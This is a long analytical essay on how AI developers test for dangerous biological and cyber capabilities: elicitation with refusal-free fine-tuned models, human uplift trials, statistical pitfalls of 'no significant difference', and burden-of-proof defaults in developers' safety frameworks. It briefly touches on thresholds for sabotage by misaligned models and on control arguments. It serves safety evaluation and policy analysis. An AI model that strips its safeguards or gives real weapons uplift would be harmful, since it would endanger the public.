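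The remaining difficulty is that an evaluation team that can outdo amateurs may not match a state's weapons programme. Barnett and Thiergart think states have little reason to use a model no better than their own experts, but would have one if it exceeded human ability or made attacks possible on a much larger scale. OpenAI imagines an adversary with a budget of a few million dollars, which leaves out a government willing to spend a hundred times as much.

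Team B could state these limits in its claim: "Ten specialists worked for a month with a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and fine-tuned it on expert examples, but could not get useful help with this step. We do not expect individuals or small groups without the weights to do better before our next test in six months." This sounds less impressive than "ruled out", but readers can tell what evidence would disprove it.

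### What graver harms require

Higher stakes call for more evidence, but repeating the same test is usually a poor way to get it. After a fair number of attempts, the chance that the method itself is flawed limits what further attempts can show. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 percent with the Standard harness, and changing the harness raised the score to 98 percent. Repeating the Standard run a thousand times would only have given testers a more precise estimate of a score of about 17.5 percent.

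Suppose Team B gets another month. It should start by reading the transcripts of the failures, which takes little effort, and fixing the spurious ones. Then it could fine-tune a version of the model on examples written by virologists, and give the model to a second team that builds its own scaffold without seeing the first one. It should also try the whole procedure on a control model. Running 10,000 more attempts with the same prompts would help if the model succeeds very rarely under them, but this becomes worthwhile when the fixes, fine-tuning and new scaffold no longer raise the score.

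A levelling-off in scores is evidence of a model's limit only if the techniques tried are different enough from each other. Astra's score was levelling off near 63 percent as its reasoning effort rose, but all of those runs used the same harness. OpenAI's cybersecurity tests of gpt-oss combined several kinds of training and sampling, so their small gains are better evidence of a limit. However, those tests still relied on basic scaffolds, and scaffolding was what improved GPT-4 Turbo's results.

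The stakes also affect whom the testers have to outdo. Team A can test for what an ordinary tout would manage, because a few unusually clever touts will do little damage if it is wrong about ticket puzzles. A single success could be enough to start a pandemic, so Team B has to consider the most capable person who might plausibly want to start one, even if nearly everyone else who tries would fail.

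Strong elicitation is risky because it may produce a more harmful model than the one under test. OpenAI did not release the weights of its fine-tuned copies and described the training only in outline. A developer with weak security might be wiser to use a milder method and a larger buffer.

Expert help can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in a novice's hands. Wallace and colleagues note that a novice would have lacked the expertise to assemble some of their training data. If gpt-oss had reached High after that training, OpenAI would have had to repeat the test, reducing the expert help until it matched the abilities of the attacker in question.

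## What studies of bioweapons assistance can rule out

Team B could recruit novices, give half of them the model and compare the two groups' results. An uplift trial like this tests the team's claim more directly than prompting the model does, because the claim is about the difference the model makes to a person. Several such trials have reported "no significant difference", which readers can easily mistake for a finding that the model doesn't help.

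### From exam questions to real harm

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks evidence on biological risk in four tiers, from least to most convincing: theoretical arguments, tests of a model on its own, real-world uplift trials, and actual incidents or near misses. Stronger evidence is harder to get. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while a laboratory trial with enough participants costs millions.

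A low score on a knowledge test is good evidence that a model can't help an attacker, provided that the attacker would need the knowledge and the testers elicited what the model knows. A high score is ambiguous, because a model that can answer exam questions may still be unable to guide a person through months of practical work. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed the evaluations of eight developers and found that models scored close to the maximum on most publicly described biology benchmarks. Knowledge tests can therefore rule out very little for the best models.

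Predicting a novice's performance from a model's score assumes that the novice can get the same answers out of the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption. Across eight benchmarks, novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices without them, but they still did worse than the models alone.

In a study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. The difference in success rates is smaller than that ratio suggests. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 54 percent of the model group would have, which is 2.7 times the rate. A protocol that looks feasible to a grader may also fail in the laboratory. But the study could also understate what people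 can do with the model, because someone who writes a poor protocol may do better in the laboratory, where they can ask the model about each problem as it comes up.

Even a laboratory trial differs from an attack. Ho and Berg point out that it may overestimate uplift if the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, or if the stand-in task is too easy. It may also underestimate uplift, because attackers can take longer than the participants and may be more determined.

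### The 2026 laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest published trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work alone on five tasks, which used harmless materials to imitate stages of work with a virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

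Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome, the number of people who would complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

However, the model group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in keeping cells alive in culture, where 68.8 percent succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but became significant when Hong and colleagues counted only people who had attended at least 35 sessions. When they divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

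Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95 percent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5 percent probability of any uplift. This estimate makes better use of the data than the main comparison, but they decided on the analysis after the trial. Researchers who choose an analysis that late are freer to pick one that gives an interesting answer, so the estimate deserves somewhat less trust than one from an analysis registered in advance.

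A per-task estimate can also understate the effect on a whole project. If a model multiplied the success rate by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.9. The pooled analysis doesn't show such compounding. Its estimate for the core sequence is only 1.32, but the interval is again wide (0.69 to 2.35).

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no uplift"

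A significance test measures how surprising the results would be if the model made no difference. Five successes in one group and four in the other wouldn't be surprising. But those results might not be very surprising if the model made a large difference either, and the test doesn't measure how surprising they would be in that case.

A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. With so few successes, the trial had only 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent. It would have missed a tripling 27 percent of the time.

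On these figures, a trial like this would report "no significant difference" 64 percent of the time if models doubled the odds, and at least 95 percent of the time if they had no effect. The likelihood ratio is about 0.67, so the result is hardly any evidence against a doubling. Team B needed a likelihood ratio of 0.004 at a loss ratio of 1,000.

The actual counts are stronger evidence than the phrase, since the model group did slightly worse. By a rough calculation, the counts are 0.4 times as likely if models double the success rate as if models have no effect, and 0.14 times as likely if models triple it. This is evidence against mid-2025 models giving novices a lot of help with the whole sequence, but it is not nearly strong enough to rule that out when the stakes are high.

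### Choosing the largest tolerable uplift first

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers use equivalence testing instead of reporting "no significant difference" as a finding about safety. Before the trial, researchers choose a margin, the largest uplift they would tolerate, and afterwards they check whether the results exclude anything larger. They start by assuming that the uplift exceeds the margin and reject that assumption only if the data exclude it, rather than assuming no uplift as they would in an ordinary test. A small, noisy trial will therefore usually fail an equivalence test, even though an ordinary test of the same data would usually find no significant difference.

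The full method uses two tests, one for each end of a tolerable range. For a claim about weapons, only the upper end, or margin, matters, because a model that makes attackers less successful is not a concern. If the whole confidence interval for the uplift lies below the margin, researchers can rule out an uplift larger than the margin at that level of confidence. If the margin falls inside the interval, the study doesn't settle whether the uplift exceeds it.

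The table applies this to the pooled estimate of 1.42. The third column gives the approximate probability that the true uplift exceeds the margin, assuming the estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The last column gives roughly how many people each group would need in a new trial of the core sequence to have a 95 percent chance of excluding the margin. This calculation assumes that models make no difference and that 6.6 percent of people succeed without them.

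| Largest tolerable uplift | Does the interval (0.74 to 2.62) exclude more? | Chance that the uplift is larger | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | No | About 41% | About 2,200 |
| 2 times | No | About 13% | About 770 |
| 3 times | Yes | About 1% | About 300 |

The registered comparison gives the same three answers because its interval also ends at 2.62. A developer could therefore say that mid-2025 models probably did not triple novices' success on tasks like these within eight weeks, but it could not rule out a doubling.

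Even the margin of 3 may not be enough for Team B. If an uplift above 3 would make a false negative 1,000 times as bad as a false positive, the odds of such an uplift must be no higher than 1 to 1,000, but they are about 1 to 110. A fitted curve is also least reliable at its far end, so the true chance could easily be half or twice the estimate of about 1 percent.

The order of the steps matters because a developer that sees the interval first can choose a margin of 3 just because its model passes. Hong and colleagues call the likely uplift modest and note that their estimate excludes ratios above 2.6, but whether 2.6 is modest depends on the consequences outside the laboratory. If 100 people tried to cause a pandemic, each with a 1 percent chance of success, a ratio of 2.6 would raise the expected number of pandemics from 1 to 2.6. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example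 of the smallest effect worth worrying about. The trial comfortably excludes an increase that large, but fivefold seems a lenient margin for harm on this scale.

Ratios can also mislead when the success rate without the model is high or very low. In the cell culture task, 55.3 percent of the internet group succeeded. Even if everyone in the model group had succeeded, the ratio would have been only 1.8, so any model would pass a large enough trial of this task at a margin of 2. If nobody succeeds without the model, a single success with it makes the ratio infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a sign that the model has given people a new ability and deserves the highest scrutiny, but it can also happen by luck. If everyone in a trial of this size had a 1 percent chance of success with or without the model, there would be no successes in the internet group and at least one in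 the model group about a quarter of the time. Researchers should report the counts and the difference in percentage points as well as the ratio.

### How the significance level divides the errors

In an ordinary trial, researchers set the significance level at 5 percent, which limits how often they will report uplift when there is none (a false positive). They do not set a limit on false negatives in the same way, so that rate depends on the number of participants and the size of the effect. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the false positive rate was at most 5 percent, and the false negative rate for a doubling of the odds was 64 percent.

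That division suits a field that wants to avoid announcing effects that don't exist, but it is a strange choice when missing an effect could contribute to a pandemic. Raising the significance level to 20 percent would have cut the false negatives to about a third without adding participants. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend keeping the level at 5 percent and recruiting enough people for 95 percent power. This would be a great improvement, but it would make the two errors equally likely, even though they argue that a false negative is worse.

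A dispute in 2024 centred on the division of errors. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Everyone answered written questions on five topics, and graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which had been written with GPT-4's help.

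Experts scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy with GPT-4, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift", but acknowledged that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that OpenAI had hidden an effect by using the Bonferroni correction. With ten comparisons, the correction lowers the significance threshold for each from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. Marcus argued that the correction makes sense when searching through unrelated results for anything interesting, but that OpenAI had one obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate. He thought a simple test of the combined accuracy scores would have been significant, and he read an OpenAI footnote as implying the same.

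Marcus is right about the correction, but some of his other evidence is weaker than he suggests. He notes that on all five topics, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, and that five coins all land heads only once in 32 tries. But the same 50 experts answered all five questions, so the whole pattern could have arisen because the stronger experts happened to be in the GPT-4 group. He also points to one topic on which four of 25 experts reached that score with GPT-4, compared with one of 25 without it. A split at least that favourable to GPT-4 would happen by chance about 17 percent of the time.

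The most doubtful part of OpenAI's conclusion is the upper limit implied by "at most". An average gain of 0.88 points may well be mild, but a trial that can detect only very large effects cannot establish a low upper limit. OpenAI was more careful when discussing its results. It thought that GPT-4 without refusals might increase experts' access to dangerous information, and it warned against relying on statistical significance alone.

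Vaccaro and colleagues agree with Marcus that strict corrections can hide real risks, and ask for results both with and without them. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi recommend the Bonferroni correction for tests of many dangerous abilities, but they assume that the model has each ability until the tests show otherwise. Under that assumption, a stricter significance level makes it harder to declare the model safe. OpenAI's analysis started by assuming that GPT-4 makes no difference, so the stricter level made it harder to find a danger.

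Walsh (2024), by contrast, thought the same conclusion might be an overstatement, even with the wording "mild uplift in biological threat creation", because the participants had only looked for information and had not made anything. Both critics can be right, since GPT-4 may have helped people write better answers without bringing any of them much closer to a weapon.

A few days before OpenAI published its trial, the research organisation RAND reported a null result of its own. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a red-team study in which small teams acted as attackers and wrote plans for an attack, some using a language model and the internet and others using the internet alone. According to DailyAI, the plans written with a model were marginally less viable, and no team produced a workable one. RAND concluded that the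 models of the time "did not measurably change the risk".

RAND's study could have missed a modest effect of the model. Members of a team influence each other, so each team provides only one independent result, and differences in the members' backgrounds also affected the plans. OpenAI gave several possible reasons why its findings differed from RAND's, including its larger sample, use of individuals instead of teams, and access to a model without refusals. Mouton said that RAND's result did not rule out future models closing the gap.

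### Anthropic's claim about novel weapons

Anthropic has separate capability thresholds for help with known and novel chemical and biological weapons, and for its best models it now tries to rule out only help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons.

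Anthropic had already found significant uplift in an earlier model. For its 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, it ran a trial in which 33 biologists with doctorates wrote plans for dangerous scenarios. Those with a model earned 64 percent of the available marks on average, compared with 37 percent for those with only the internet. But the graders considered none of the plans fully viable.

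Unlike RAND and OpenAI, Anthropic detected uplift, of about 1.7 times in the scores, and based its negative finding on the fact that nobody's score had reached the top. That argument is reasonable if a plan with one serious mistake is useless, but much weaker if an attacker could discover the mistake and correct it. The small number of plans also limits the argument. Even if all 33 biologists had used a model and each had written one plan, the absence of a viable plan would be compatible with up to about 9 percent of such plans being viable.

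It is hard to design a good trial for novel weapons. Researchers can check a plan for a known agent against what experts already know, but they can't do this for an agent that nobody has made, and making it to test the plan would be unethical. The uplift ratio is also of little use if biologists without a model almost never succeed. OpenAI has the same difficulty with its claim that GPT-6.2 is below Critical in biology, which it bases partly on two experts' impressions of the model's ideas. Novel weapons might cause the most harm, so a claim to rule out help with them should need the most evidence, but the evidence for it is currently some of the weakest.

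Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons on 26 May 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern", according to the change log for its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023). Two weeks later, in June, it published its judgement that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold. A developer may have good reasons to improve a badly worded threshold, and Anthropic published a marked-up version showing the changes. But readers cannot tell from "not crossed" alone whether the revision affected the result. Anthropic could settle this by giving its verdict under both versions whenever a threshold has changed since the previous model.

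### Results without reasons

Critics of developers' biological evaluations often accept the scores but question how the conclusions follow from them. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, examined reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI wrote that its models were not yet able to help novices create known biological threats, but were close. Yet its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of the company's four biology tests and did well on the fourth. OpenAI did not explain why these results fell short of that capability threshold or what results would have met it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind reported scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores.

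Stein-Perlman found that Anthropic's report on the Claude 4 models used a set of biology tests that the company had earlier said it no longer considered valid for ruling out dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had reached that view with Claude Sonnet 3.7, because that model's scores were too close to the maximum. The Claude 4 report noted that the new models were below the threshold and did not mention the earlier view.

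Ho and Berg question the threshold in another of Anthropic's tests. In a planning trial for Claude Opus 4, people with only internet access scored 25 percent, and Anthropic set the level for significant additional risk at five times that baseline, or 125 percent. If scores cannot exceed 100 percent, no model could reach this level, so staying below it is no evidence about whether a model is dangerous (the likelihood ratio is exactly 1). Ho and Berg acknowledge that the scale might go higher, but Anthropic did not publish the range.

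Other reviewers have made similar complaints. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' reports with a reporting standard called STREAM and recommends that developers be more transparent in areas where they still disclose little. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls for tests with clear controls and realistic conditions, and warns policymakers against requiring tests without them.

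These critics do not claim to have shown that the models were dangerous. Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations provide no strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to make bioweapons, but do make it plausible. They therefore thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. The missing explanation weakens a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability more than it weakens the case for a precaution, because a developer can justify a precaution by pointing out what it doesn't know.

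One reader replied to Stein-Perlman that very high thresholds may be sensible, since a model can do well on short tests and still be of little use in long, practical work. This is a fair reason not to treat a high score as proof of danger, but it cannot support the claim that a model is safe. If the tests are such a poor measure of practical help, the developer needs other evidence that the model doesn't provide it.

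### Secrecy, cost and skill

Developers have good reason to withhold some details, because a marking scheme for a plan to make a weapon would show an attacker which mistakes to avoid. Ho and Berg accept this, but point out that developers also leave out details that seem harmless, such as the range of possible scores and who did the testing. For the sensitive details, SecureBio suggests that developers share the tests privately with outside auditors, who could then reproduce the results. Stein-Perlman mainly asks developers to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, which would reveal very little to an attacker.

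Cost is a better excuse for not running laboratory trials. SecureBio thinks researchers might manage one a year, but not one for every model. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. If models only get better, a finding of uplift still applies to later models, but a finding of no uplift soon goes out of date.

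SecureBio proposes linking the two kinds of test. Researchers would study the records of a laboratory trial to find where models misled people or failed to help them, then look for cheap tests that detect the same failures. In the 2025 trial, models often gave wrong answers about which materials people needed for one task. If a newer model gets those answers right, that is a reason to expect more uplift from it, even without a new trial. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores and running human trials only as spot checks or when a model's predicted uplift is too high. Neither method can be more reliable than the trials it is based on, and only one large trial has been run so far.

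Participants' skill at using models also makes the results harder to interpret. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had four hours of training in using models, and 40 percent of those with models never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More skilled users might have got more out of the same models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. But participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so practice alone might not have helped much.

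Novices may also be the wrong people to test. SecureBio expects that the first people to misuse AI this way will be those who could almost have done it already. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the experts gained more from GPT-4 than the students did, although only the experts had the version that didn't refuse. The large laboratory trial tested only novices, so it cannot rule out uplift for a trained biologist who is stuck on one last step.

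## Who bears the burden of proof when a capability cannot be ruled out

A developer with a finished model usually can't wait for a laboratory trial with trained biologists. It has to decide now, on the evidence it has, whether to treat the model as capable. The burden of proof determines who must supply the evidence and what people assume if that evidence is insufficient.

### Two burdens and a default

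Lawyers distinguish two burdens of proof. A party with the burden of producing evidence must offer enough to make a question worth considering. A party with the burden of persuasion loses if the decision-maker is still unconvinced after hearing everything. The default is the outcome in that case.

The burden of producing some evidence and the burden of persuasion can fall on different parties. In an English criminal trial, the prosecution has to persuade the jury, which acquits if it is not persuaded. A defendant who claims self-defence must point to some evidence of it before the prosecution has to disprove it. A rule for AI could similarly require critics to give a specific reason to suspect a capability before the developer has to persuade a regulator that the model lacks it.

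If everyone agreed on the loss ratio and on how likely a model is to be capable, they could decide by comparing expected losses and wouldn't need a default. In practice they disagree about the probability. Suppose all 153 of Team B's attempts fail. If its test certainly works, the odds that the model is capable are about 1 to 10,000, well within the team's limit of 1 to 1,000. A critic who sees a 2 percent chance that the test cannot detect the capability puts the odds at about 1 to 200, which exceeds the limit. Neither side can prove its view of the test, so the default determines whether the model gets safeguards.

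### When finding nothing is evidence

Finding no evidence that something exists can be very good evidence that it doesn't, but only if somebody has looked properly. A railway's timetable lists all its trains, so if it doesn't list a midnight train, you can conclude that there isn't one. You can conclude very little if a friend glances at the platform and sees no train. The two cases differ in how likely you would have been to find evidence of the train if it existed, which is what a likelihood ratio measures.

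Anthropic's policy of May 2025 set out what a proper search for a dangerous capability would involve. To keep a model under its ordinary safeguards, the company had to do four things:

- make a compelling case that it had identified the most likely and most consequential ways of causing harm, and had not left out any that carried substantial risk
- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the skills, explain the results, and check that they didn't come from faults in the tests
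- show that researchers with enough resources to represent realistic attackers couldn't get useful results, even from versions without safety training
- forecast informally whether more training and better elicitation would raise the scores before the next round of tests

A null result from testing like this would be informative. Without the second and third requirements in particular, a null result could easily be due to a weak search.

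Outsiders see only what a developer publishes, so the absence of alarming results from a system card is evidence of safety only if the developer would have published such results.

### Presuming that a model is incapable or capable

If developers may presume that a model is incapable, it has no special safeguards until someone shows that it needs them, whereas if they must presume that it is capable, it has safeguards until someone shows that it doesn't. The choice of presumption changes the decision only when the evidence is unclear, but it also affects how much evidence a developer will look for.

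Suppose one model in five has a dangerous ability. A quick test detects it in half of the capable models and a thorough test in 95 percent, and neither test gives false alarms. A developer that may presume a model lacks the ability unless a test detects it will add safeguards to 10 percent of its models if it uses the quick test, and to 19 percent if it uses the thorough one. If it finds safeguards costly, it has a reason to choose the quick test, or no test at all.

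Now suppose the developer must presume that a model is capable unless the chance of that falls below 2 percent. If the quick test finds nothing, the chance is still 11 percent, so the developer must keep the safeguards. If the thorough test finds nothing, the chance is about 1.2 percent, and the developer may remove them. This gives it a reason to pay for the thorough test. But a developer that can't afford that test must keep safeguards on all its models, although four in five don't need them.

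Presuming capability is a form of acceptance, so it doesn't require anyone to believe that the model is capable.

### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

Anthropic's May 2025 policy said that if the company couldn't make the four-part case, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would then have to apply AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stronger set of safeguards against misuse and theft, and confirm that the model didn't need the still stronger ASL-4. A footnote warned that the company might go through a long period in which it couldn't rule out the risk, even though models were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

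Claude Opus 4 was the first model to which Anthropic applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. The ASL-3 threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model clearly outperformed Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tasks and did better on tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3, though it had not determined whether the model required it.

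Anthropic therefore ran separate models that screened prompts and answers for help with biological weapons, and offered rewards to people who found ways around them. It protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust these protections if it later concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. Until the company had evidence that the model did not need them, the protections would stay in place.

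Anthropic did rule out the need for ASL-4. The ASL-4 threshold concerned substantial help for state weapons programmes, which start with expert teams, so a model could well be near the lower ASL-3 threshold and far from this one. But the policy required the same four-part case for ruling out either. Anthropic therefore needed positive evidence that Opus 4 couldn't help a state programme, and its uncertainty about whether the model could help novices didn't provide that evidence.

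It is less clear how much the default influenced the decision. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company had already decided to protect its next most advanced model whether or not the model needed it. The company wrote in its announcement that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution", but also that a developer in its position has to apply the higher level. The case shows that a company can follow such a default when it has prepared for it, but not what this company would have done if the safeguards hadn't been ready and the default had meant delaying the release.

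### ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent in July 2025, treating the model as High although the company said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. Its tests included written questions about biological threats and about solving problems in the laboratory. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests more often, monitored conversations about biology and took action against accounts that misused the model.

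That wording doesn't reveal the default. Readers can tell that OpenAI presumed capability only from what it did.

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels and sets an early-warning level below each one. In August 2025, its model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reported that the model had enough technical knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to trigger the early warning for helping novices. The company had not determined whether the model had reached the critical level, and released it with additional safeguards as a precaution.

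An early warning is easier to act on than "we cannot rule it out", because the developer chooses a score in advance and can check whether the model reaches it. The developer may still be uncertain whether the model has the dangerous capability, but has already decided how to respond. This works only if the tests are sensitive enough and the buffer between the warning score and the critical level is large enough.

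### GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in GPT-6 Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), citing expert opinions and internal tests from the previous few days that had shown large advances in cybersecurity and in coding without supervision. IT Brief New Zealand quotes the company as saying that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical.

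Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the assessment as preliminary and compares it to the company's approach to biology in 2025. OpenAI had not yet made a classification, but it responded immediately. Business Standard's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* reports that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and moved development into isolated environments with restricted network access. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's safety framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

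On 18 August, OpenAI still wrote only that Astra "may meet" the threshold, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. On 1 September, after gathering more evidence and running more tests, the company said it believed Astra did meet it. OpenAI then needed safeguards against two dangers, which it described as malicious people using the model and the model taking harmful, unauthorised actions. Fortune (2026) reports that only a handful of partners would get its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities.

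The default therefore mattered for 25 days. If OpenAI had presumed that Astra was below Critical until proven otherwise, it could have continued with weaker security while the model very probably already had the capability. This supports precaution, but it is only one case. To judge how well such defaults work, we would also need to know how often further testing clears a model and how burdensome the safeguards are in the meantime.

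In all four cases, the developer added safeguards after the model had done well on its tests. None said its main reason was that the tests had been too weak to show anything. A strict presumption of capability would also require safeguards for a model that scored badly in a hurried test with poor elicitation, because the low score wouldn't show that the model lacks the ability. Developers have so far used "we cannot rule it out" mostly in response to alarming evidence, which is a weaker rule than the one in Anthropic's 2025 policy.

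### When tests become too easy

A developer can sometimes rule out an advanced ability by showing that a model lacks a simpler one. Anthropic used this method in 2025 for its two thresholds on automating AI research. It considered both ruled out if a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This is reasonable, since a model that can't do those tasks is unlikely to be able to replace a researcher.

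The method stops working once models pass the simpler test. Suppose 99 percent of models with the dangerous ability would pass it, and so would 90 percent of the strongest models without it. Failing would still be good evidence that a model lacks the ability, with a likelihood ratio of 0.1. But strong models rarely fail, and passing is almost no evidence, with a ratio of 1.1, so the developer needs a harder test or a different argument.

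Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article from early 2025, describes how quickly models approached expert scores on biology tests. Researchers released the Lab-Bench tests in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75 percent at correcting errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79 percent for human experts with internet access. Lawrence Chan of METR told the outlet that developers had been implicitly relying on low scores to justify their releases. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year".

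The prediction was largely right about models helping novices with biological weapons, a risk for which Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted stronger safeguards within months. It was too broad, because developers still make inability arguments about higher thresholds and scheming. Chan expected developers to argue instead that a model can't do dangerous things while they are watching it closely. In early 2025, he thought the field was "not at all" ready to test such control arguments.

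Anthropic has described this problem most openly in the area of AI research. In February 2026, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Under its policy, crossing the threshold would have required a written case about the risk that a model would pursue misaligned goals. Anthropic did much of this work anyway. It had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 with its determination.

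This is a good response to a doubtful verdict, because it makes less depend on whether the verdict is right. But the company still had to choose between "not crossed" and "cannot rule out", and it chose the more favourable wording as its confidence was falling. It is fair to ask how uncertain the company would have had to be before the default in its 2025 policy applied.

METR faced a related difficulty in June 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Once a model can do nearly every task in the set, small changes in the tasks or the statistics can change the estimate a lot. METR said its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust, but still gave a judgment on the model. An evaluator can do this responsibly if other evidence supports the judgment, such as records of what the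 model does in real work. The judgment then depends on that evidence, and readers should not treat the time horizon as confirmation.

### The rules developers now follow

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The July 2026 version no longer includes the general promise to act as though a threshold has been crossed when Anthropic can't show otherwise. For each threshold, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer "make a strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. It promises to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against help with known chemical and biological weapons, but says it can't commit to following all of its industry-wide recommendations alone.

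The July version assigns the burden of proof differently for different thresholds. The threshold for sabotage by a misaligned model applies as soon as it is "plausible" that a model with wide access could cause lasting harm, and the developer must then argue that this won't happen. The threshold for automating AI research applies only if the developer determines that its models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or that AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. If the developer can't tell whether either is true, this threshold doesn't apply.

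That could be a serious weakness, because the company is not sure it would notice the change. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a November 2026 report by TechCrunch, describes a filing in which the company said it might soon reach the threshold. It admitted that it had not always recognised significant acceleration immediately and might not recognise it in time in the future. It also said that no current model had crossed the threshold and that it was considering another update to its policy.

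OpenAI's framework sorts models into High and Critical, and the company has applied safeguards for a level that it couldn't rule out. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. But it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it states where the burden should lie without yet setting a fixed standard of proof. In November, OpenAI said that its requirements were slowing releases and that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

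The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework relies on early warnings. When a model triggers one, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response. The company must also review a safety case for some releases of models that reach a critical level.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the only one of these sets of rules that a company did not write for itself. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Signatories must elicit capabilities with at least state-of-the-art methods, including those available to people likely to misuse the model, and leave a safety margin for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test. They may go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable.

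| Rule | What the developer has to show | If it can't show this | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
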